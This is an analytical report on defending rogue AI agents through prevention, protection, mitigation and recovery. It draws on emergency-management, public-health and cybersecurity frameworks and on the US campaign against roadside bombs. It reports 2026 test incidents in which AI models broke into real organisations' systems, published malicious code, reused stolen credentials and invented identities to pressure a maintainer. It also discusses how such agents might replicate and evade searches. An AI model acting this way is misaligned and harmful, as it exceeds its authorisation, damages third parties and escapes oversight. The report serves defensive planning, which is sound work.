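# Prevention, Protection, Mitigation and Recovery as Defences Against Rogue AI Agents

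## Rogue AI agents and the ways to defend against them

A rogue AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that acts outside the control of its developer, its user and everyone else. An ordinary AI agent is a program that takes a goal from a person, plans its own steps towards it and carries them out with tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment account. Someone can normally correct it or switch it off, but nobody can do this to a rogue agent, at least for a time.

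A society has broadly three ways to defend itself against a rogue AI agent. It can find and stop the agent, keep the agent away from what it needs, or prepare so that a successful attack does limited harm and the damage is repaired quickly. These defences demand different things of the defender. A spending limit on a bank account works the same way whoever is trying to spend, but hunting an intruder through a network requires someone who can anticipate the intruder's next move. The policy question is how much of the work requires this kind of anticipation, and whether people with good tools can do it or another AI is needed.

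### What counts as a rogue agent

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on the risks of general-purpose AI, defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The last condition is demanding, and a defender cannot know on the first day of an incident whether it will be met. The term "rogue agent" does not include this condition, so it covers both a program that an engineer could shut down in a minute once somebody notices it and one that nobody can shut down.

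The Safety Report also distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems work against oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer supervise them. Rogue agents belong to the active kind, but they need not bear people any ill will. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) traces its scenarios to AI systems trying to achieve their goals.

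A rogue agent differs from one that a criminal directs, even where the damage looks the same. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes AI worms (malicious programs that spread by themselves) that people release on purpose from agents that copy themselves on their own initiative. The police can arrest the person behind a directed agent, and that person may be able to call off the attack, but nobody directs a rogue agent. Defences that restrict access work much the same against both.

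An agent that starts under someone's control can also become rogue during an incident. A worm, for example, becomes a rogue agent once its author can no longer recall it, whatever the author intended. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the deliberate release of highly agentic systems as one of the routes to loss of control.

### What a rogue agent needs in order to last

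METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, described the problem as "autonomous replication and adaptation" in July 2023 and as "rogue replication" in 2024. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) sets out the 2023 version, in which an agent makes money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, buys computing power, and copies itself.

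METR's framework did not require the agent to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An agent might instead run on a model that a company serves over the internet, in which case the company could stop it by cutting off its access.

Four needs follow from this picture:

- computing power, to run at all and to run more copies;
- money, to pay for the computing power and for other services;
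- credentials, meaning the accounts, passwords and proofs of identity that open those services;
- human help, for whatever the agent cannot do itself.

Bengio and colleagues point out that a rogue AI that still depended on human labour could pay individuals or companies to complete tasks. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) lists what he calls survival dependencies: data centres, networks, power, production and robots. He argues that an AI system would need all five to function at global scale, but that some of them could be enough for it to survive in one region.

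It is uncertain how close today's AI systems are to persisting on their own. The Safety Report, published in February 2026, found that models persisted only in certain laboratory settings and could not reliably pass the identity checks required to use cloud computing. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) examined 19 studies and rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies on it conflicted. It rated loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible", which is a grade of the evidence rather than a probability. Its evidence covers models only up to mid-2025, a year before the incidents described below.

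### Two cases from the summer of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to find hidden information on a fictional network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that in six of 141,006 runs its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access.

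Three models were involved, and they behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs its written reasoning at some point identified the system as real, and the attack continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package ran on 15 real systems, one of them at a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that company to go further into its infrastructure.
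- An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found them in late July. The two organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing.

The Mythos 5 run also shows two of the four needs, credentials and money. The model needed an account to publish its package, an email address to get the account, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried to obtain money for the phone number and failed, but it then found another way to get the account, so this single checkpoint only delayed it.

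The second case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cyber exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. One agent left behind accounts and instructions, which later agents found and used.

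AISI's security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, three days after the conduct began, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. They found no resulting real-world harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second testing organisation disclosed similar cases on 4 August, the same day as AISI.

For hours or days, the agents did things that nobody had authorised and nobody was correcting, so they fit the wider definition of rogue agents during that time. The incidents do not amount to loss of control in the Safety Report's sense, since the testers could end the runs, and did. Anthropic adds that it saw no evidence of a model pursuing "a goal of its own", and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. This is a developer's judgement of its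 own product, published before the outside review that Anthropic was discussing with METR.

AISI's findings somewhat weaken the operational explanation. Faulty instructions had led some agents to believe that the task had no legitimate solution, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed to solve it as intended. The agents were still working on the task they had been set. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the spirit that grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted.

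Neither case gives a reliable rate for ordinary use. The frequencies are very different, at six runs in 141,006 and ten in 122, and the testers had removed the usual safeguards in both cases.

### A formula for the loss

A simple formula shows where each kind of defence acts:

Expected yearly loss = attempts × chance of access × (immediate harm + daily harm × days to restore)

Prevention, also called interdiction, means finding and stopping a particular hostile actor before or while it attacks, which lowers the number of attempts. Protection, or denial of access, keeps any hostile actor from the targets and resources it needs, which lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds. The terms in the brackets belong to resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover. Resilience consists of mitigation, which means acting in advance to make a successful attack less harmful, and recovery, which means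 restoring systems and removing the weakness that the attacker used.

Suppose an organisation faces 20 attempts a year, each with a 10% chance of success. A successful attack costs $5m immediately, plus $1m a day for the 10 days that repairs take. On average, two attacks succeed each year at $15m each, so the expected annual loss is $30m. The table shows the effect of halving one term at a time.

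| Term halved | Kind of defence | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | $30m |
| Attempts, from 20 to 10 | Prevention | $15m |
| Chance of access, from 10% to 5% | Protection | $15m |
| Immediate harm, from $5m to $2.5m | Mitigation | $25m |
| Daily harm, from $1m to $0.5m | Mitigation | $20m |
| Days to restore, from 10 to 5 | Recovery | $20m |

Prevention and protection reduce the loss more here because their terms multiply everything else in the formula. The size of their advantage depends on the numbers. If repairs took 100 days, the yearly loss would be $210m, and halving the repair time would cut it to $110m, almost as good a result as halving the attempts. The formula also leaves out the cost of each halving, and a backup system may well be cheaper than a manhunt.

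Rogue agents strain the formula in three places.

Adversaries adapt to defences. A program can try again with little effort, so if a defender halves the chance of access and the agent responds by making 40 attempts instead of 20, the loss returns to $30m. The agent may also turn to a less defended target, shifting the loss from one organisation to another, which researchers who study crime and security call displacement.

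When an agent can spread by copying itself, a fast response can be worth more than prevention. Suppose the harm starts at $1m a day and rises by a fifth every day as the agent adds copies. Ten days of harm now cost about $26m, and the yearly loss is about $62m. Cutting the repair time to five days reduces the yearly loss to about $25m, while halving the number of attempts reduces it only to $31m.

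Some harm, such as deaths, leaked secrets or a permanent loss of control, is irreversible, so it has no recovery time. An average over years is also a poor guide to an event that a society might suffer only once.

### When the defender must be an agent

Bengio and colleagues describe agents as entities that observe their environment and act in it to achieve goals. Agency comes in degrees and depends on affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions open to the agent. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, has none but may be highly intelligent. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Bengio and colleagues hold that an AI system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing one would remove most of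 the risk.

The same account applies to defenders. A door lock has no goals and no knowledge. A non-agentic AI, or tool AI, may know a great deal, but it only answers questions or scores requests and pursues no goal of its own in the world. Scientist AI is meant to be a system of this kind. Bengio and colleagues propose it as a guardrail that would estimate the harm in another system's planned actions. They also warn that a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers. Agency is therefore a property of the whole arrangement. A security team that consults a tool AI is an agent even though the tool is not, because the people supply the goal and take the actions.

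Three questions help to decide what a given defence requires:

1. Must the defender choose actions that nobody listed beforehand?
2. Must it answer the opponent's moves during the event?
3. Must it do so faster than people can decide?

If the answers to the first two questions are both yes, an agent is needed, though this may be people with tools. If the answer to the third is also yes, there is good reason to use an AI agent.

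Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers for accidental loss of control, in which AI systems interact in ways that nobody can supervise and cutting the connection ends the problem. He compares them to the automatic trading halts on stock exchanges and the emergency shutdown of nuclear reactors. A circuit-breaker reacts faster than any person, but it can take only the one action that engineers chose years earlier. For an AI system that works to undermine human control, he recommends escalating measures instead, because such a system adapts to the response.

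The defenders of summer 2026 needed less agency than the word "rogue" might suggest. The open-source maintainer had to judge a piece of code and either approve or refuse it. AISI's staff ended the runs and isolated the machines, and no agent tried to stop them. Whether people can act fast enough depends a good deal on where the agent is. An hour was enough for AISI, whose agents ran on its own machines. The package that Mythos 5 published was also online for about an hour, but 15 systems had run it before the registry's automated security removed it.

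## How emergency management, public health and cybersecurity classify defences

Emergency managers, doctors and computer security specialists classify defences differently, and people who plan for rogue AI agents borrow terms from all three fields, although the meanings vary between them. "Prevention" can refer to a police raid, a vaccine or the way a company trains its models, so two officials who agree that prevention should come first may want to fund different things.

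The schemes also have gaps. The first US emergency management scheme had no category for stopping an attacker, and the main US cybersecurity framework still has none. Public health has detailed methods for stopping a disease early, but diseases, unlike attackers, do not plan.

### The four phases of emergency management

American emergency management grew out of preparations for war. Jackman and Beruvides write in *Hazard Mitigation Planning in the United States* that early disaster research, from about 1950 to 1965, depended almost entirely on military funding and dealt mainly with order and morale in wartime. Charities such as the Red Cross provided most disaster relief. Federal help was a last resort and often came late, through special acts of Congress.

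By the 1970s the result was a patchwork. The police, the fire service, the utilities and the ambulance service in one area might each have an emergency plan, with few references from one plan to another. The National Governors' Association, which represents the governors of the US states, studied the problem in 1978. Its 1979 report described a "comprehensive" emergency management with four phases. Jackman and Beruvides give the working definitions that followed in 1985:

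- mitigation: assessing the risk from a hazard and trying to reduce it;
- preparedness: writing a response plan, training staff and arranging supplies;
- response: carrying out the plan and limiting secondary damage;
- recovery: getting vital services such as electricity working again, and providing temporary housing, food and clothing.

The governors wanted the phases to apply to every kind of risk, "attack, man-made, and natural". This became known as the all-hazards approach, in which officials develop capabilities, such as being able to evacuate a town, that are useful whatever causes the emergency.

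The phases overlap and form a cycle. A town that rebuilds its houses on higher ground after a flood is recovering from one disaster and mitigating the next. Officials have used this cycle for decades, but there is little agreement about where it came from (Coetzee and van Niekerk, 2012, *Tracking the evolution of the disaster management cycle*). Research on the phases of a disaster goes back to the 1920s, so the governors were probably organising existing ideas.

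None of the four phases includes stopping an attacker, although the governors listed attack among the risks. They presumably meant a Soviet nuclear strike, which no governor could have intercepted. A state could limit the harm and repair the damage, but only the armed forces could reduce the number of attempted attacks.

### Five mission areas after 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 changed this. *National Preparedness* (Reese and Stienstra, 2021), a report for the US Congress, describes what followed. In December 2003 President George W. Bush issued a directive on preparing the country for terrorist attacks and natural disasters, which covered preventing attacks as well as responding to them. Hurricane Katrina then exposed serious failings in federal and state preparedness. In 2006 Congress passed a law requiring the president to develop a national preparedness goal and a system for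 reaching it.

President Barack Obama met this requirement with Presidential Policy Directive 8 (PPD-8) on 30 March 2011. The first edition of the *National Preparedness Goal*, published that September, set out five mission areas: Prevention, Protection, Mitigation, Response and Recovery. Preparedness, previously one of four phases, became the name for the whole framework. The profession still has no consensus on the number of phases, according to Government Technology's *How Many Phases Are There in Emergency Management, 4 or 5?*

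The second edition of the *National Preparedness Goal* (2015) limits Prevention to imminent terrorist threats, including attacks already under way and follow-on attacks, while Protection, Mitigation, Response and Recovery apply to all hazards. According to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) training page *National Preparedness Goal*, the restriction comes from Presidential Policy Directive 8 (PPD-8), which defines prevention as preventing imminent threats.

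Two reasons for the restriction follow from the Goal's description of the work. Prevention relies on intelligence, law enforcement and homeland defence, which are of little use against a hurricane. An imminent terrorist threat also triggers a counterterrorism response in which the government may use every instrument of national power, and a government has good reason to reserve such a response for a small class of emergencies. Everyday work against smugglers, criminals and terrorists whose plans are less advanced therefore comes under Protection.

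This makes the boundary between the two areas partly a matter of urgency, as the Goal's core capabilities show. These are 32 abilities that the country needs in order to meet the Goal, and FEMA assigns three of them to both Prevention and Protection:

- Interdiction and disruption covers everything from delaying a threat to arresting the people behind it. Under Prevention, officers intercept particular people, vehicles and cargo with a connection to an imminent attack, and cut off its funding. Under Protection, they act against criminal and terrorist activity in general.
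- Screening, search and detection follows the same pattern. Under Prevention, officers start an immediate search for the people and networks behind an imminent attack. Under Protection, they screen cargo, baggage and travellers as a routine.
- Intelligence and information sharing has practically the same targets in both areas.

One other capability, infrastructure systems, belongs to both Response and Recovery. Three belong to all five areas: planning, public information and warning, and operational coordination. Half of the 32 capabilities belong only to Response, Recovery or both. Only forensics and attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack and how, belongs to Prevention alone.

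The hunt for a rogue AI agent would probably fall under Protection rather than Prevention. An agent that breaks into a company to get computing power has no political aim, so it would not be a terrorist in the ordinary sense. The Goal's cybersecurity capability, which is part of Protection, already includes operations against malicious actors. Investigators might do the same work under either heading, but the heading could affect which agency leads and what powers it has.

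### The American move away from all hazards

The 2015 edition of the Goal appears to be the latest. According to FEMA's *National Preparedness Goal, Second Edition*, the revision added one capability, fire management and suppression, and put more emphasis on imminent threats in the description of Prevention. FEMA made minor administrative changes in March 2025.

The policy around the Goal has changed more. The White House's *Executive Order 14239* (2025) gave officials 240 days to review the national preparedness policies, including PPD-8, and told them to move away from an all-hazards approach and take account of the findings of a council on FEMA's future. CBS News' *Trump-appointed FEMA Review Council proposes major redesign of federal disaster response role* (2026) reported that the council delivered its report nearly six months late and proposed giving the states far more responsibility.

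In June 2026 the White House's *National Resilience Strategy* said that the all-hazards approach "has reached the limit of its utility". It set a "National Resilience Goal", under which no adversary or hazard should be able to hold the country at risk. The strategy does not mention the Preparedness Goal, and PPD-8 appears to remain in force. CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, has moved in the same direction. Its plan, as described in MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*, gives lower priority to "threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches" and aims to remove adversaries' footholds, meaning access they keep for later use.

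Rogue agents are a hard case for this debate. An all-hazards measure such as a spare generator doesn't require predicting what will cut the power, which is an advantage against a threat with almost no history. The White House wants a National Risk Register that quantifies each risk, but nobody has loss records for estimating the cost of an agent that stays loose for months. The strategy also warns against planning for "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios", and officials could decide either way on whether a rogue agent is one.

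Critics of all-hazards planning have a point about adversaries, since an attacker, unlike a storm, may look for the town with the weakest flood defences. This doubt predates the current administration's policy. Baird's *The "Phases" of Emergency Management* attributes much of the confusion over emergency management's terms to the unresolved question of whether the all-hazards approach is adequate for homeland security. It seems reasonable to keep both general measures, such as a generator, and measures aimed at attackers, such as a search for footholds, because they serve different purposes.

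### Public health's levels of prevention

Doctors use "prevention" far more broadly than the US government does. Hugh Leavell and Gurney Clark, two American professors of public health, popularised the usual three-level scheme in a 1950s textbook.

Cervical cancer shows how the levels work. Almost all cases begin with a lasting infection by the human papillomavirus (HPV), and the abnormal cells that result usually take many years to become cancer. This gives doctors three chances to act:

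- Primary prevention keeps the disease from starting. A child receives the HPV vaccine before any contact with the virus.
- Secondary prevention finds the disease before it causes symptoms. A woman has a screening test, and a doctor removes any abnormal cells.
- Tertiary prevention limits the damage from established disease. Doctors treat the cancer and check for its return.

Under this scheme, almost everything a defender does is some kind of prevention. An identity check that keeps a rogue agent from renting a server is primary prevention, a search that finds the agent early is secondary, and the clean-up, which an emergency manager would call recovery, is tertiary.

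In *An Operational Classification of Disease Prevention* (1983), Robert Gordon of the US National Institutes of Health used "prevention" more narrowly, for measures that people take before they suffer from a disease. He sorted these measures by who should receive them. Universal measures are for everybody, selective measures are for groups with above-average risk, and indicated measures are for individuals in whom an examination has found a warning sign. Gordon reasoned that everyone can have a measure that is cheap and safe, but one that is expensive or has side effects makes sense only where the risk is higher.

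The vaccine against cervical cancer is a universal measure in countries that offer it to every child. Women with HIV have about six times the usual risk of the disease, and the World Health Organization advises them to begin screening earlier and repeat it more often. This additional screening is a selective measure. Removing abnormal cells is an indicated measure, because only women with a worrying test result need it.

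Gordon's question of who should bear the burden of a measure is useful for AI policy. An identity check for every customer of a cloud company would be a universal measure. Both cases from the summer of 2026 began in cybersecurity tests, so the organisations that run such tests are an obvious high-risk group. Stricter isolation of their test networks would be a selective measure. A bank takes an indicated measure when it freezes one account because the account is suddenly being used to buy server capacity in many countries. This measure burdens everybody else the least, but it depends on somebody noticing the unusual purchases.

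In the late 1960s William Haddon, a physician who headed the first US federal agency for road safety, divided accidents into pre-event, event and post-event phases and sorted safety measures by when they act. Good brakes and sober drivers act before a crash, seat belts during it, and ambulances afterwards. For each phase he considered the people, the vehicle and the surroundings separately. Road safety campaigns had long concentrated on careless drivers, and Haddon's phases drew attention to measures such as seat belts that save lives whatever caused the crash.

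Haddon's phases fit the formula for expected loss quite closely. The number of attempts and the chance of access belong to the pre-event phase, which soldiers who deal with roadside bombs call "left of boom". The immediate harm belongs to the event phase, and the daily harm and days of repair belong to the post-event phase. The scheme does not separate pursuing one dangerous driver from fitting better brakes to every car, since both happen before the event. That difference matters little for most accidents, but against a hostile actor it is the difference between prevention and protection.

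### What the disease model misses when the threat plans

Germs also adapt, and influenza viruses change so quickly that manufacturers update the vaccine every year. But viruses change through random mutation, and the versions that spread best become more common. A capable AI agent, unlike a virus, might study a defence in advance, choose its targets by how poorly they are defended and try to persuade the people who detect it that they are mistaken. In AISI's tests, an agent invented several identities to put pressure on the person who had to approve its code.

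Screening is the first defence that a rogue agent's planning weakens. A single screening test for cervical cancer misses many cases, but regular screening works well because the disease develops slowly and a later test often catches what an earlier one missed. Suppose 1,000 copies of a rogue agent exist and each search finds 70% of those remaining. If each miss is random, 300 copies remain after one search, 90 after two and 27 after three. If the copies that survive the first search have learned what it looks for and avoid it, later searches find nothing and 300 remain, though the defender may believe only 27 are left.

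It also weakens the protection people get from their neighbours. When nearly everyone is immune to measles, an infected person is unlikely to meet someone who can catch it, so the few people without immunity are fairly safe. Suppose that 95 out of 100 companies have good defences. A worm that picks its targets at random reaches a vulnerable company in one attempt out of 20. An agent that can inspect all 100 with little effort goes straight to the other five. Anthropic's internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets, which suggests how little effort inspection may take. Partial coverage can therefore displace attacks onto the companies without good defences, whereas measles vaccination would have slowed the disease for everyone.

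An opponent that can plan may also attack the means of recovery. Criminals who hold data to ransom routinely try to delete the victim's backups first, whereas a car crash does not damage the ambulance on its way to the scene. A defender against such an opponent therefore has to protect the means of recovery as well as the things to be recovered.

Much of the disease model still applies despite these objections. An offline backup remains useful even if the attacker knows about it, as long as the attacker cannot reach it. Early detection matters as much for an agent that copies itself as for an infection, because the harm grows every day in both cases. The model is most reliable for malicious software that spreads blindly, and least reliable for an agent that can observe the defence and has time to respond to it.

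### The six functions of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework

Cybersecurity specialists deal with opponents who plan, so one might expect their scheme to include stopping them. The best-known American scheme comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government body that publishes technical standards. NIST wrote the first version in 2014 for operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids. Its *Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* (2024) is for organisations of every kind and has six functions. In a hospital, for example, they would work roughly as follows:

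- Govern: the board decides how much risk the hospital will accept, who is responsible for security and what it expects from suppliers.
- Identify: staff list the hospital's computers, data and suppliers, and look for weaknesses in them.
- Protect: staff control who can log in, train their colleagues, keep software up to date and make backups.
- Detect: staff monitor the network for signs of an attack and analyse what they find.
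- Respond: staff investigate the incident, contain it, remove the intruder and notify the people who need to know.
- Recover: staff restore systems from clean backups, check that they work and keep patients and partners informed.

Version 2.0 of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework added the Govern function. The 2014 version had the other five functions and covered responsibility and policy mostly under Identify. Giving these a separate function brings security decisions to senior managers, who control the budget.

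NIST advises organisations to work on the Govern, Identify, Protect and Detect functions continuously and to have Respond and Recover ready at all times, rather than treat the six as steps in a sequence. NIST's guide to incident response now uses the same functions. A weakness in one function can stop the others from working. For example, the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach after its models broke into their systems had not noticed the intrusions, so they had no reason to respond or recover.

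None of the framework's functions covers pursuing an attacker outside the organisation's own systems. Under Respond, staff can remove an intruder from the hospital's network and pass information to the police.

NIST wrote the framework to help an organisation manage its own risks. In the US, pursuing attackers is the state's job. Few hospitals have the staff or intelligence sources to pursue a foreign hacker, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to enter another person's computer without authorisation. The act exempts lawful investigations by police and intelligence agencies, but not victims who want to strike back. A counterattack could also damage an innocent company, because attackers often work through computers they have taken over from somebody else.

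This division is a problem for any attacker that can move, because a gang removed by one hospital can go on to the next. The first hospital's expected loss falls, but the number of attempts across the country may stay the same.

An AI agent can run only on computers, and nearly every computer has an owner. If every owner found and removed a rogue agent, it would have nowhere left to run, and nobody would need to pursue it. A criminal who loses access to a hospital's network, by contrast, still has a laptop at home. Ordinary security work could therefore do more against a rogue agent than against a criminal gang. But some owners would not look for the agent, some would search poorly, and a few might want to keep it running, so somebody would still have to deal with the remaining computers.

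### Six measures in three schemes

The table classifies six measures against a rogue agent by the five mission areas, the three levels of prevention and the NIST functions. The last column gives the term this report uses for each measure from here on.

| Measure | *National Preparedness Goal* | Public health | NIST Framework | Term from here on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the identity of everyone who rents computing power | Protection | Primary prevention | Protect | Protection |
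| Searching networks for an agent that has escaped | Protection, or Prevention in a case of imminent terrorism | Secondary prevention | Detect, on the organisation's own network | Prevention |
| Disabling the servers from which the agent operates | Protection, or Prevention in a case of imminent terrorism | Primary prevention for those it has not yet attacked | None, unless the organisation owns the servers | Prevention |
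| Keeping offline copies of important data | Mitigation | Tertiary prevention in effect, though it needs work beforehand | Protect | Mitigation |
| Disconnecting machines that the agent has entered | Response | Secondary prevention | Respond | Response |
| Restoring systems and closing the weakness that the agent used | Recovery | Tertiary prevention | Recover, with later improvements under Identify and Protect | Recovery |

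Some of these placements are matters of judgement. The Goal's cybersecurity capability covers restoring electronic systems as well as protecting them, so a strict reader could put almost every measure in the table under Protection. The Goal also tells planners to include cybersecurity in every mission area, which supports spreading the measures across those areas.

Offline backups are the hardest defence to classify because staff make them before an attack but they are useful only afterwards. NIST puts them under Protect because it groups them with other safeguards that an organisation maintains in normal times. Emergency managers put this kind of measure under Mitigation because it reduces the consequences of a disaster. The difference matters for budgets because money listed under "Protect" may go to backups, which do nothing to keep an agent out.

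Disabling a rogue agent's servers is similar to draining the pools where mosquitoes breed, which public health workers do to prevent new infections. But the pools do not move, and the workers usually have the authority to drain them. A rogue agent may have rented its servers from a company abroad, and it may have copies elsewhere.

### Words that clash, and their meanings from here on

"Prevention" is the most confusing of these terms because its meaning differs between fields. In US homeland security it means stopping an imminent terrorist attack. A doctor is more likely to think of vaccination, although the term also covers screening and even treatment. In AI safety it usually refers to alignment, which means training or designing AI systems to do what people intend and never go rogue. Bengio and colleagues' proposal for a non-agentic AI is prevention in this sense, since it removes a source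 of danger before anyone has to defend against it.

"Mitigation" also means different things in different fields. Emergency managers generally use it for work done before a disaster. *The Four Phases of Emergency Management*, an information sheet for the public, counts anything that prevents an emergency as mitigation, along with flood and fire insurance. In the NIST framework, "incident mitigation" is part of Respond and refers to containing and removing an intruder during an attack. Climate scientists use the word for cutting the emissions that cause the problem, and call preparing for the effects "adaptation". AI companies often call any safeguard a mitigation.

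"Resilience" has also become broader. In the White House's 2026 strategy, it includes deterring adversaries and hardening systems against cyberattacks, so it covers most of what the 2015 Goal put under Protection. In epidemiology, an "agent" is whatever causes a disease, such as a virus, and the word doesn't imply goals. Research on how societies adapt to AI has added another set of terms: avoidance, defence and remedy.

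From here on, prevention, protection, mitigation, recovery and resilience have the same meanings as in the formula for expected loss. Prevention is therefore broader than in the Goal, because it also covers hostile actors who aren't terrorists and attacks that aren't imminent. Mitigation covers only measures that people take in advance, so it excludes containment, which NIST calls mitigation. Containment is part of response, which is action during an incident to limit harm and stop it from spreading.

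Alignment keeps its own name. It reduces the number of rogue agents that appear, while the defences above deal with those that appear anyway.

Some cases remain borderline, most commonly between protection and prevention. A simple test helps here: a protective measure, such as an identity check, would still work unchanged against a different attacker. Compiling and acting on a list of the accounts that one particular agent has been using is prevention, because the list would have to change if the attacker did.

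A single action can also serve as both prevention and response. When AISI's staff ended every run within an hour of the alert, they stopped the agents and limited the harm. The two are separate when the defender cannot reach the agent. A company can then respond by disconnecting its own machines, but somebody else has to stop the agent.

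## Stopping the attacker first: the US campaign against roadside bombs

An improvised explosive device (IED) is a homemade bomb. Insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan often hid IEDs in or beside roads. The first one to kill American soldiers in Iraq exploded in a taxi near Najaf on 29 March 2003. *The single most effective weapon against our deployed forces* (Atkinson, 2007) reports that by September 2007 insurgents had carried out more than 81,000 IED attacks in Iraq, and that the bombs had caused nearly two-thirds of the 3,100 American combat deaths.

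The US campaign against roadside bombs is a useful test of prevention because the military tried to stop the bombers and limit the harm at the same time, and auditors and economists examined the results.

### Left and right of boom

Soldiers picture a bomb attack as a timeline with the explosion, the "boom", in the middle. On the left, somebody pays for the attack, somebody else buys the explosives and detonators, a bomb-maker builds the device, and a team plants it. On the right, the blast hits a vehicle and injures the people inside, and medics treat them. A raid on the bomb-maker's workshop is therefore "left of boom", while armour and field surgery are "right of boom".

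"Left of boom" covers more than prevention. A crew that clears bombs from a road works before the explosion, but its work is protection because the crew removes any bomb, whoever planted it.

Army officers talked as early as 2003 about moving "left of boom", meaning acting before a bomb went off. Atkinson, who drew on more than 140 interviews, found that most of the effort still went into stronger vehicles, better medical care and dealing with the explosion itself. The military spent more than $3bn on 14 types of jammer, which block the radio signals used to set off bombs. Some also blocked American radios.

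The bombers could respond to armour by using more explosive. In August 2005, the deadliest roadside bomb US troops had yet faced in Iraq exploded under a 26-ton armoured carrier (Atkinson, *You can't armor your way out of this problem*, 2007).

### JIEDDO's three lines of effort

In January 2006 the Pentagon created the Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization (JIEDDO) to lead the campaign. It had grown from a 12-man Army task force to a staff of about 3,600 by the time the U.S. House of Representatives held a hearing on its future. JIEDDO mainly paid for equipment, analysis and training, while military commanders did the fighting.

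It divided its spending into three lines, which War on the Rocks' *How the IED Won* describes in some detail:

- Attack the network: act against the people who finance, build and plant the bombs, through strikes, raids, detentions and control of bomb-making materials.
- Defeat the device: find bombs, clear them and protect troops from them.
- Train the force: prepare troops to work where there are bombs.

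Attacking the network is prevention. Defeating the device combines protection, such as jammers, with mitigation, such as armour. Training supports both attacking the network and defeating the device.

### How to attack a network

The first step is gathering intelligence. Technicians examine bombs that failed to explode, because the wiring, parts and fingerprints may link devices found in different towns to the same maker. More intelligence comes from informers, prisoners, captured phones and aircraft. General Montgomery Meigs, a former head of JIEDDO, said in The Week's *IEDs* that the bombs came through "a social network in the community".

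Analysts then map this network. A senior defence official told Atkinson that Iraq had at least 160 insurgent cells, whose members included financiers, strategists, bomb-makers and "emplacers", who plant the bombs. The map should also show suppliers, since one seller of detonators may serve several cells.

The next step is to choose whom to strike, which depends largely on how long the network would need to replace that person. Suppose a bomb-maker supplies several cells that together plant 20 bombs a month. His arrest prevents up to 60 bombs if they need three months to find another bomb-maker, but almost none if a trained deputy takes over the next morning. An emplacer who needs little training is usually a poor target, though he may lead investigators to somebody more important.

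The commander also has to decide when to strike. Outside the Beltway's *Killing Terrorist Leaders Prolonging War on Terror?* argues for watching a cell for longer and then hitting all of it at once, so that nobody has time to hide or flee. The FBI takes a similar approach to organised crime. However, the cell may go on planting bombs while the commander waits.

In earlier wars, US forces could disrupt an enemy's command network by shutting off the power. This was no longer a simple option in Iraq, because the insurgents used the same communications infrastructure as the rest of the population (Nextgov, *The hidden killers*, 2007).

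After a strike, analysts watch the network reorganise. ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, describes groups that moved resources from planning attacks to protecting themselves, searched for spies and turned to simpler attacks. After a series of US drone strikes in spring 2016, Islamic State executed at least 43 alleged spies in three months. These reactions take effort from the group, but they also change the network, so analysts have to map it again.

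### What JIEDDO could not measure

By 2010 Congress had given JIEDDO more than $17bn. *Warfighter Support* (2010), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that JIEDDO still had no reliable way to measure the overall effect of this spending. It mostly measured its own activity, such as how quickly it answered urgent requests from the field. JIEDDO officials replied that they could not establish a statistical link between their work and bombing trends.

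JIEDDO did not always use the evidence it had. At a general's request, the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, compared bomb incidents before and after one initiative intended to reduce them, and found that incidents had risen in the areas that used it. JIEDDO told GAO that it had not analysed these data because they would not show that the initiative worked.

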